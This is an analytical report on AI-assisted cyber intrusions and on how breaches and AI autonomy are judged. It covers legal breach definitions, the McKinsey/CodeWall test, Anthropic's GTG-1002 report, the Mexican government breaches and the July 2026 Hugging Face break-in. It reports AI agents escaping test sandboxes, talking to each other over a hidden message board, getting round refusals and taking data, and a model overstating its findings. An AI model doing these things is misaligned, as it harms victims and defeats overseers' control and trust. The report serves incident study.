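Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), access to personal data is enough for a breach, even if nobody copies or misuses the data. Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data. If the employee identifier that CodeWall's agent retrieved belonged to someone in one of McKinsey's European offices, the event probably met this definition.

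An organisation's duties after a breach depend on the risk to people. Article 33 requires it to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected when the risk is high. Compensation under Article 82 instead requires "material or non-material damage". In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that violating the regulation does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. Later that year, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's revenue agency that exposed the data of more than six million people, it held that fear of future misuse can be damage if the claimant proves that the fear is well founded.

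American states differ on whether unauthorized access alone is a breach that a company must notify people about. California's Civil Code defines a breach as "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data" that compromises its security, confidentiality or integrity. Florida's statute requires only "unauthorized access". New York's law covered acquisition alone until 2019, when the legislature added access and told companies to look for signs that someone had viewed, used or altered the information.

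These laws also define personal information narrowly, mostly as a name combined with something like a social security number, a driving licence number or bank details, or as a username with its password. A chat message about a client's strategy can be extremely sensitive without meeting that definition. An intruder could take millions of such messages from a company, and these statutes would not require it to notify any customer.

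The central US case on lawsuits over risk is *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had marked people's files as possible matches with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged many people who had nothing to do with the list. During the period in question, TransUnion sent businesses misleading reports on 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the class that sued, and did not send out the files of the other 6,332.

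The Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 had suffered a concrete injury from the false alerts. It compared the other files to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a drawer. The majority held that a risk of future harm can justify asking a court to prevent it, but does not by itself support a claim for damages. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that it is not speculative to expect a company that sells credit reports to sell one.

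The 6,332 people whose credit files TransUnion never sent out are in roughly the same position as people whose data was reachable but never read, though the comparison is limited because no outsider broke into TransUnion. Lower courts have since had to decide what counts as disclosure when someone does break in. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), a federal appeals court let a former employee sue after criminals posted her data online, though nobody had yet misused it. Another went further in *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), holding that the exposure of a woman's name and Social Security number to a hacker was a concrete injury because it resembled the public disclosure of private facts.

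The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has separate tests for crimes and for lawsuits. It is a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The Senate committee that reported on the 1986 version said that merely observing data counts as obtaining it, so a prosecutor need not prove that anyone removed or copied the data. A company suing under the act usually has to show at least $5,000 of "loss" within a year. The act defines loss as any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring data, as well as revenue lost because service was interrupted.

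Under that definition, the cost of an investigation can count as a loss even when the investigators find nothing. McKinsey hired an outside forensics firm, whose fee probably passed $5,000 within days, so the break-in almost certainly cost McKinsey money. The cost would have been much the same whether the database held 46.5 million messages or a tenth as many. Whether McKinsey could recover it depends on whether its disclosure policy authorised the test.

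Suppose the garden shop with 40,000 customers also hires out diggers, and so keeps each customer's driving licence number. The tests give different results for three things an agent might do there.

| Test | The agent learns only that there are 40,000 customers | A program on the shop's server searches every record and reports "no match" | The agent copies every record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data breach (GDPR) | Arguable, since a total identifies nobody | Yes | Yes |
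| Breach under Florida's statute | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Breach under California's statute | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Federal crime, if intentional and unauthorised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shop can sue under the hacking statute | If it has $5,000 of loss | If it has $5,000 of loss | If it has $5,000 of loss |
| Customers can seek damages in federal court | Probably not | Disputed | Often, especially if the data is then published |

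If a model on its developer's machines searched the records, rather than a program on the shop's server, the records would have left the shop. A California lawyer could reasonably call that acquisition, even if the operator deleted everything the same evening.

### Incidents and hazards

Public databases of AI failures face the same choice between events and risks, and their rules differ. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and near misses count as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) instead counts near misses as incidents, and notes that no definition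 was generally agreed as of July 2025.

The OECD's definition of an incident requires harm, but its list of harms is broad. Perset and Aranda include breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so unauthorised access to a European's personal data could be an incident even if nobody lost money. Perset and Aranda also count financial and reputational harm to organisations as harm to property, so the cost of a forensic investigation would count.

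The OECD's monitor labels the McKinsey break-in an incident on the grounds that unauthorised access to messages, files and accounts was "a clear harm to property". This reason fits the definitions poorly, because access to a message is neither a financial loss nor damage to a reputation. The forensics bill or a breach of data protection law would have been a better reason. The OECD cautions readers against reporting the monitor's content as the organisation's official view.

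Software wrote that reason. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, then sort the individual articles in the same way. If an event's label differs from those of its articles, the monitor uses the most common label among the articles. Another model writes the summary from three of the articles. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles report. The label therefore depends on how journalists worded the story. If enough of them write "accessed" where the evidence supports only "accessible", the monitor can label a hazard as an incident.

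According to a page on its earlier rules, the human-edited AI Incident Database excluded flaws that nobody had exploited, a test the McKinsey case passes easily. The newer *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), published on 1 October, is stricter about demonstrations. By default, it excludes proof-of-concept security demonstrations that cause no harm and no credible near harm. It defines a near harm as a chain of events that could readily have produced harm if something outside the system had not intervened. An event counts if a worker switches off a robot in time, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and stops.

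CodeWall's agent is closer to the second robot. CodeWall says that it designed its tests so that the agent would hold back, and that nothing outside stopped the agent. The case might still qualify, because the agent entered a live system and the exclusion is only a presumption. But under the new guide, an editor would have to say what the harm was. The existing entry, *Incident 1412* in the AI Incident Database, which Atherton edited, lists McKinsey, its employees, Lilli's users and "Privacy" as allegedly harmed but doesn't name a loss to any of them. The only report attached to the entry is CodeWall's own post.

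### "We found no evidence of access"

Finding no evidence of access is less informative when the logs are incomplete. Suppose that before the investigation, access is as likely as not, so an intruder read the data in 500 of 1,000 such cases. If the logs reveal access 60% of the time, investigators would catch 300 of those cases and miss 200. Assuming they never raise a false alarm, they would also find nothing in the 500 cases where nobody read the data. Access therefore occurred in 200 of the 700 cases with no evidence, so finding nothing lowers the probability of access from 50% to about 29%.

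If the logs would reveal access 95% of the time, the investigators would miss only 25 of the 500 cases with access. They would find nothing in 525 cases, including those 25, so the probability of access falls to about 5%. The same announcement from two companies can therefore leave very different amounts of doubt, depending on their logs.

The result also depends on the starting probability. If there were already good reasons to put the probability that the intruder had read the data at 90%, finding nothing would lower it only to 78% with the weaker logs and to 31% with the better ones. An intruder's description of what it read is one such reason, although the intruder may be exaggerating.

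McKinsey's denial contains two claims that deserve different amounts of confidence. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, quotes McKinsey's 9 March statement to The Register, which covered the researcher "or any other unauthorized third party". The claim about the researcher is easier to check, because CodeWall had told McKinsey what it did and when, and investigators could look for traffic from its addresses over a few days. To check the claim about everyone else, they would have to search the whole period in which the flaw was open for an intruder nobody can describe. Price says the flaw had gone unnoticed for more than two years, and McKinsey announced its conclusion eight days after CodeWall's first email.

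Companies often delete logs after a few months to save space. Suppose the garden shop keeps them for 90 days, and an intruder was equally likely to come on any day of the two years that its order page was vulnerable. Even a perfect search of those logs would catch only 12% of intrusions. Finding nothing would lower a 50% probability of an intrusion only to 47%, so the result would hardly be worth announcing.

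The type of attack also affects the odds. Digital Health Insights explains that Lilli checked the values that visitors sent to its search function but not the names of the fields that held them, and the agent put its database commands in those names. A web server's ordinary log records the requested address and the size of the reply, but usually not the body of the request. If Lilli received its searches in the body, as is common, the attack might have left entries that looked like ordinary searches with replies of unusual size. The database's own logs would be far more informative. McKinsey has not said which logs its investigators had.

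A company that wanted people to rely on the sentence could say which systems it logged, how far back the logs went and whether they recorded every read. It could also have someone repeat the attack on a copy of the system to see whether the investigators notice. That would measure their detection rate, at least for attacks of that type.

### When an intruder can change data

McKinsey's denial and most of the press coverage concerned who might have read what. But CodeWall also claimed that its agent could write to the database, which may have been the greater danger. Copying data leaves the original intact, but an intruder who changes the dilution instructions for a weedkiller on a shop's website could injure people who have never heard of the break-in.

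Digital Health Insights notes that if an intruder had rewritten Lilli's system prompts, the change would have been hard to detect from outside because the chatbot would have kept answering. At 500,000 prompts a month, Lilli would have answered about 115,000 prompts in a week under the altered instructions. Consultants might have put those answers into their own documents, and restoring the database would not have corrected those documents.

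Copying a file is worse than altering it in one respect, because the owner can reverse an alteration after finding it but can't make a thief forget what the file contained. An alteration becomes more dangerous the longer it goes unnoticed.

Laws differ in how they treat the alteration of data. The GDPR counts it as a type of breach, but only for personal data. The US hacking statute defines damage to include any impairment of the integrity of data, whatever the data is about. State notification laws usually wouldn't cover a rewritten chatbot instruction, because it contains no personal information such as a social security number. A company's chatbot could therefore give corrupted advice for weeks without the company having to tell the clients who relied on it. An agent can also do this kind of damage without reading any records. For example, one of Anthropic's models published a malicious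 software package that ran on 15 systems.

### Is access an injury in itself?

People who think access alone can amount to harm can start with ordinary intuitions about privacy. Someone who reads a stranger's diary wrongs its owner, even if they put it back and never mention it. American privacy law has long treated intrusion on a person's private affairs as a wrong, even if nothing is published. Employees who typed messages to Lilli did not agree to let a start-up's software read them, however good the start-up's intentions.

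Losses from stolen data can come years later, and victims can rarely prove which of several leaks a fraudster used. If only traceable losses count as harm, many careless companies will appear to have harmed nobody. Waiting for a loss also wastes a chance to prevent one, since a hole that a researcher's agent found in two hours was open to criminals as well. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes near misses partly because reports of them can help people prevent a recurrence and notice new risks early.

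The opposing argument is that if access counts as harm, a count of harms would measure the size of databases. By that standard, CodeWall harmed the people described in billions of records at BCG in an afternoon, though almost none of them will ever notice any effect. It would also put a test that led to a repair in the same category as a theft that led to fraud, even though the test may have prevented the theft. Firms that sell hacking agents would gain most, because they could advertise the largest harms without causing any loss. People warned every time someone could have read their data may also stop opening the warnings.

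The argument about privacy is strong for records that someone read, but much weaker for records that were only reachable, because nobody has learned what they contain. The argument about early warning applies to reachable data, but it supports reporting the event and repairing the flaw promptly, which a company can do without claiming that anyone was hurt. An accurate report on the McKinsey incident would describe a serious flaw, confirmed access to at least some data about staff, the probable cost of an investigation, and no known loss to a client. It would present the figure of 46.5 million messages as a measure of what the flaw put at risk.

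## How much of an attack did the AI carry out itself?

The AI's share of the work matters for judging the threat from future attacks, though it doesn't change the harm to people whose records were copied. If one operator with an agent can do what used to take a team, attackers can go after many more targets. If the agent only speeds up chores that older tools already handled, defenders can mostly carry on as before.

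The best-known argument over this began with Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November. It describes a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It called the operation the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

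As with McKinsey, later accounts inflated the numbers. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* is one of the more careful articles about the case, but it opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations, when that was the number it targeted.

### What Claude did and what people did

Anthropic divides the operation into six phases. First, a person entered a target and convinced Claude that the work was authorised security testing. Claude then mapped the target's systems, often for several targets at once. In the third phase, it looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and checked that the code would work. A person then read its findings and approved the attack. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials and used them to reach further systems. It then extracted data and sorted it by its value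 as intelligence. The sixth phase was documentation, which Claude wrote throughout the operation so that another operator could take over.

People still decided whether to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper, and which data to take and keep. A shorter account by Anthropic, quoted in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), mentions "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Anthropic seems to use "campaign" for the work against a single target. If so, 30 targets could have required up to 180 such decisions, though attacks that failed early would have needed fewer.

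The full report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic says its investigation validated the successful break-ins, but it doesn't explain how or say whether any victim confirmed them.

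### Where the 80 to 90% came from

Anthropic inferred Claude's share of the attack from the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, and did not publish a count of steps. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, several a second, which is faster than anyone can type. Far more text went into Claude than came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen data rather than explaining things to a person.

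Both observations are good evidence of automation, but neither shows what percentage of the attack Claude carried out, and other software did some of the automated work. The attackers had built a framework, a program that split the attack into small tasks, handed them to copies of Claude and kept track of progress. Claude also used existing tools such as network scanners and password crackers. If Claude starts a scanner that probes 5,000 addresses, Claude's share of the work depends on whether that counts as one operation or 5,000.

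Anthropic also measures the two shares against different totals. It credits Claude with 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work and people with 10 to 20% of "total effort". Choosing targets is strategic work, so it counts toward total effort but perhaps not toward tactical work. The percentages don't match the times in the two examples either. If short jobs got short reviews, the operator supplied only 3 to 5% of the working time, and the rest of the human effort must have gone into something the examples leave out.

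The human share is also the part Anthropic could observe least, because it saw only what passed through Claude. Carefully validating every result in ten minutes is hard, so some of that validation probably happened where Anthropic couldn't see it.

The estimate also depends on the starting point. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part of the system was building the framework, which people had to do. An estimate that starts when the operator enters a target leaves out this work. Klein thought the operation would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. He said it still needed a human operator, so Anthropic had not called it fully automatic.

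### The critics' case

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, and many others repeated the complaint. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that other organisations therefore couldn't tell whether the same group had attacked them.

The Stack quoted a longer list of missing items from a security specialist who writes as djnn. The list included domain names, file hashes and the names of the tools, and djnn concluded that the report "smells like bullshit". In a post quoted in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), Beaumont wrote that the omission "strongly suggests they don't want to be called out". He expected the indicators to point to open-source tools that existing defences already catch.

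There is little disagreement about the tools. Anthropic writes that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools and put its own effort into connecting them. The dispute is about what this means for future attacks. Ars Technica reports that many researchers compare AI with Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit that is useful but never made attacks much more severe. Anthropic expects cheaper labour to bring large attacks within reach of less experienced groups. Both views could be right, because existing defences protect only the organisations that have them.

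Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that the model could have performed so well. He asked Ars Technica why models give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else gets "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". But 80 to 90% is Claude's share of the work, not how often it obeyed or succeeded. A model can do 90% of the work and do much of it badly, which would be consistent with the false findings and the handful of successes in 30 attempts. Ars Technica also asks whether the group would have succeeded more often with more human involvement, but nobody can say without knowing how often comparable human teams succeed.

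Other critics questioned Anthropic's reasons for publishing. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being manipulated by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would shut out open-source competitors. Anthropic does benefit if people think its models are powerful, but it also admitted that Claude had misled its operators, which reflects poorly on the model.

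Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, addressed the question of autonomy most directly. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack, but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, where the model had hallucinated or how often people had to intervene. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. These would do more to check the 80 to 90% figure than indicators, because even a complete set of indicators wouldn't show whether Claude or a person gave a command.

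### Anthropic's reply and its later reports

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he said. Publishing indicators can prompt attackers to change their servers, but Klein didn't give that or any other reason for withholding them. Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information. Klein's account weakens Beaumont's suspicion somewhat, since a company with something to hide would be unwise to send the evidence to other security teams. But CyberScoop doesn't name any of the recipients or quote one who had checked the indicators.

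Anthropic released a little more detail in June 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which uses ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, to compare 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 of the catalogue's 14 broad categories. The median account used 16, and several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out for using an agent to chain ordinary techniques together, which the catalogue has no entry for. Anthropic was still sharing the technical indicators with partners in government and industry.

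By September the practice had changed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists indicators for several groups, including the attackers' internet addresses, domains and the places where they sent stolen data. It also names malware and some operators' aliases. According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, it includes snippets of the prompts and malicious code. Organisations can use the indicators to search their own records for these intruders. This resolves the main complaint about Anthropic's 2025 report for the newer cases, but the indicators don't cover GTG-1002.

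### The record from Mexico

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Researchers at Gambit Security, rather than an AI developer, provided the evidence, which they recovered from servers the attacker had used. Gambit published a post on 24 February and a technical report, *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*, on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*.

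The files contained a working record of the attack. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that the attacker sent 1,088 prompts and the AI executed 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. Claude did the hands-on work. GPT-4.1 analysed data from the compromised servers, and the attacker used its output to set Claude new tasks. Claude refused the first requests, but the attacker got round the refusals and gave it standing instructions that persisted across sessions. Claude later took some steps that no prompt had asked for, but they were consistent with those instructions, so it's debatable whether to attribute them to Claude or the attacker.

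Because the record existed, Gambit was able to bring in another firm, Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, to examine the attack on the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files, most of them AI-generated attack scripts. One script, which Dragos says Claude wrote entirely, was 17,000 lines long.

The attacker had asked Claude to explore the utility's office network. Claude identified one server as a link to the systems that run the water supply and marked it as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no interest in such equipment before. It then drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos saw no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

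Dragos could therefore establish more about this attack than anyone outside Anthropic could about GTG-1002. It confirmed that the methods were familiar, identified a decision that appears to have come from the model, and found that the most alarming part of the attack had failed. It also warns that public discussion of autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure has at times amplified fear and hype.

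The record still has gaps. Dragos and Gambit worked from the same recovered material, so their agreement doesn't show that the material is complete, and a transcript may not accurately reflect why a model acted as it did. Accounts also differ on the number of attackers, with Check Point Research describing a single operator and Live Science a small group. Anthropic has separate records of the Claude sessions. It investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, according to a spokesperson quoted in Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. Anthropic's response is useful evidence of misuse because the company has reason to play it down, but it doesn't verify Gambit's totals.

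Investigators without a transcript or a developer's records have to guess at the AI's role from what an attacker leaves behind. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, studied an April 2026 break-in at a Mexican transport organisation and published the attackers' domains and other indicators. It inferred the use of AI partly from a series of numbered scripts, each fixing problems in the last, and partly from a chatbot interface on a server the attackers used. People also write scripts by trial and error, so this evidence makes AI assistance likely but doesn't show how much there was. The security firm Volexity, quoted in The Stack, had already cautioned that no single piece of evidence can prove that an attacker used a language model.

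### Three measures of autonomy

"Autonomous" can refer to the AI's share of the steps, the number of decisions people made, or whether the attack would have continued without those people. Suppose an attack on the garden shop takes 1,000 steps. An agent carries out 990 of them, and at every hundredth step a person makes a decision the attack needs to continue, such as which of two servers to try next.

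The attack is 99% autonomous by share of steps. The second measure is the number of human decisions, which was ten. By the third, the attack isn't autonomous, because the agent alone would stop after 99 steps, a tenth of the way through.

The share of steps is the easiest of these measures to inflate. If the agent takes 990 steps and people take 10, the agent's share is 99%. Grouping the agent's steps into 30 tasks, while still counting the 10 human steps separately, lowers its share to 75%. If the agent instead makes another 9,000 requests with wrong passwords, its share rises to 99.9%, so an agent can score higher by making more mistakes.

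The Mexican totals show that the percentage reveals little about how closely a person supervised the AI. If each prompt and each command counts as one step, the AI carried out 5,317 of 6,405 steps, or 83%, which is within Anthropic's range for GTG-1002. But the Mexican attacker typed about one prompt for every five commands, which is closer to working alongside a tool than to the occasional supervision Anthropic describes.

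The two cases differ more clearly when we count decisions, with 1,088 prompts in one and four to six decision points per campaign in the other. The comparison is still rough, because many of the prompts may have been little more than "carry on", while Anthropic counted only the decisions it considered critical. It can also be hard to tell who made a decision. According to Security Boulevard, Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT's reports specified which internal targets the operator should attack next and which credentials to use. An operator who simply followed them would have decided very little. In contrast, CodeWall's agent "suggested" McKinsey, but a person had already set the conditions for that choice.

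Klein's account is fairly clear on the third measure. He told CyberScoop that Claude would list what it had found about a target, then wait for a person to review the list before testing the target for weaknesses. Without a person, the operation as the group ran it would have stopped at the first review. But the attackers may have added that pause as a precaution. Spies have good reason not to let an unreliable program run unsupervised inside a government network, even if it might have been able to continue without them.

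One way to test whether people contributed anything beyond permission would be to replace them with an automatic "yes". Suppose that in the garden shop attack, the agent recommends an option at each of the ten decisions, and one bad choice ends the attack. If its recommendations are right 80% of the time, an automatic "yes" completes the attack in 11% of attempts (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). At 95% the figure is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. A moderate gain in reliability could therefore make people unnecessary to the attack while barely changing the agent's share of the steps. Claude's frequent overstatements suggest that GTG-1002's operators did necessary work, but Anthropic hasn't published an error rate.

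Some later operations did run with nobody present. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, whose thirteen agents collected publicly available military and government material on a schedule. A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied victims' cloud files. These jobs pass the third test, but so does an ordinary nightly backup program. Anthropic notes in the same report that people still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to make money from them.

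| Case | AI's share of steps | Human decisions | Would it have continued alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden shop example | 99% | 10 | No, it stops after 99 steps |
| GTG-1002 | 80 to 90%, by Anthropic's estimate | 4 to 6 critical ones per campaign | Not past the first review, by Klein's account |
| Mexican agencies | 83%, counting each prompt and command as a step | Up to 1,088 | Probably not for long |
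| GTG-10007's collection agents | No figure | None once scheduled | Yes |

None of the three is a measure of how serious an attack was. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate, and its cases support this. GTG-10007's collection agents needed no human involvement, but the material they gathered was already public. In GTG-20006's intrusions, a person made each targeting decision, but the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

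### How many attacks count as AI attacks?

Statistics about "AI-enabled" attackers also depend on how much the AI must do for an attacker to count. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that had used Claude for malicious cyber activity. Of these, 574 (69%) used it to develop tools such as malware, often before attacking anyone. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from system to system inside a network they had already entered. A count of AI-enabled attackers could therefore include all 832, or closer to 54 if it covered only those whose AI worked inside the victim's network.

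Neither figure measures the proportion of all attackers who use AI, because the sample contains only users whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. The cases that outside researchers find are also selective. Check Point Research notes that every operation in its digest was discovered through an attacker's mistake or an AI provider's monitoring, not the victims' own defences. An attacker who runs a model on their own computers and secures their servers would be missing from both sets.

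## How was the Hugging Face break-in reconstructed, and who checked it?

Most of what outsiders know about the Mexican attack comes from one set of recovered files, while the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face left records in more places. Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets, recovered logs of the intruder's actions. OpenAI, the developer, had the agents' transcripts, and the agents had left files in public repositories.

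Three outside researchers also spent six days at OpenAI examining its records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The three published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

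### The incident in brief

OpenAI was measuring how well its publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol could hack, along with a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a known vulnerability and must write a working exploit. To prove success, the agent submits a "flag", a string of data that it should only be able to get by breaking in. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks with some safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox.

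Some of the tasks had no solution. Agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat, noticed one another's traces in a service the sandboxes shared, and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says agents also exploited flaws in this service to reach the internet. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials where anyone could read them. The next day agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into the systems behind its live website. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

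The developer of the agents that broke into Hugging Face admits, against its own interest, that they accessed and exfiltrated data. For most of CodeWall's figures, by contrast, nobody outside CodeWall knows what its agent accessed or exfiltrated.

### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company believed that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. It did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data.

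On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about an ExploitGym run. Agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and its staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July, staff reviewed files that agents had stored in an account on another company's service and found Hugging Face credentials. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the storage account and the address of the internal service that the agents used as a message board. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

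This is good evidence of identity because each company had found its part before they shared their findings. A shared credential alone would leave some doubt, since several attackers can find the same exposed password. An unrelated intruder is much less likely to have also used OpenAI's internal service and the agents' storage account. The transcripts, in which agents discuss the attack as it happens, removed the remaining doubt.

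OpenAI was partly lucky to find out when it did. Agents moving on to OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have heard first from the FBI, which Hugging Face had already contacted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance on 27 June, when an alert led its staff to a different ExploitGym run, where agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

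### Hugging Face's 17,600 actions

On 27 July Hugging Face published a technical timeline signed by Hugo Larcher, Adrien Carreira and others. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that it covers roughly 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes a passage that traces these actions to the agent's own logs on a code sandbox, rather than to Hugging Face's server logs. At least part of Hugging Face's evidence is therefore the agent's record of its own actions. The figure is also a minimum, because it counts only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

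The 17,600 actions include two days of preparation. According to OpenAI's timeline, a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal information at 04:38 on 11 July, about 50 hours after the first recovered action. The Decoder places all 17,600 within two and a half days, the time Hugging Face says the agent spent inside its infrastructure. That would be about 290 actions an hour, but the rate is about 160 over the four and a half days the timeline covers.

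The two companies' records agree on how long the agent was inside Hugging Face's systems. From 04:38 on 11 July, the time OpenAI gives, to the last action Hugging Face recovered is 57.6 hours, or 2.4 days. This agreement is weaker evidence because OpenAI had Hugging Face's timeline for a month before it published its own.

Hugging Face could see only part of what happened. Its timeline describes "an autonomous AI agent", although hundreds took part, and it had no record of what OpenAI had told the agents to do. In its first announcement, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or software supply chain. This is consistent with OpenAI's account, in which agents changed one private code repository and proposed a change that nobody merged into the live product.

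Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the break-in. Axios reports that safety guardrails on the leading commercial models blocked the analysis of malware. Hugging Face turned instead to GLM, a family of models that anyone can download and run. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI lifted the restrictions for them.

### OpenAI's transcripts and the files left in public

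The investigators needed the transcripts to determine whether someone had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues report that each agent had instructions to use one specified vulnerability and a warning that any other approach would fail. Some agents later took assignments from other agents on the message board, but the investigators found no human instruction to leave the test.

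Transcripts are weaker evidence of what happened to Hugging Face's computers. A transcript can record that a command to change a file succeeded, but only Hugging Face could check whether the file had changed and stayed that way.

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security firm working for OpenAI's outside lawyers, to validate what OpenAI calls "key findings". OpenAI's report doesn't say which findings these were or present CrowdStrike's conclusions separately. Readers are only slightly better off than they were with McKinsey, which never named its forensics firm.

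OpenAI says the agents also stored commands, results and stolen data in public Hugging Face repositories. These files are useful because outsiders could copy them while they were public, without waiting for either company to hand anything over. If a file contains private data, that data left Hugging Face's control, regardless of what is in the transcripts. But a file does not show which agent uploaded it or why, and outsiders may not be able to read it. OpenAI says one agent, for example, encrypted a private archive before uploading it.

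### What the outside investigators found

Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never used the board.

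The number of messages is an estimate based on a copy of the board that OpenAI made on 20 July. Most of the copy's roughly 1.2 million relevant entries were fragments of files, which the investigators' software had to join before counting. The figure of 700 agents comes from the transcripts, which a model read to pick out agents that had attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped the attack, for example by searching for exposed credentials. Some of the 700 may therefore never have touched Hugging Face's systems, and some took part only briefly.

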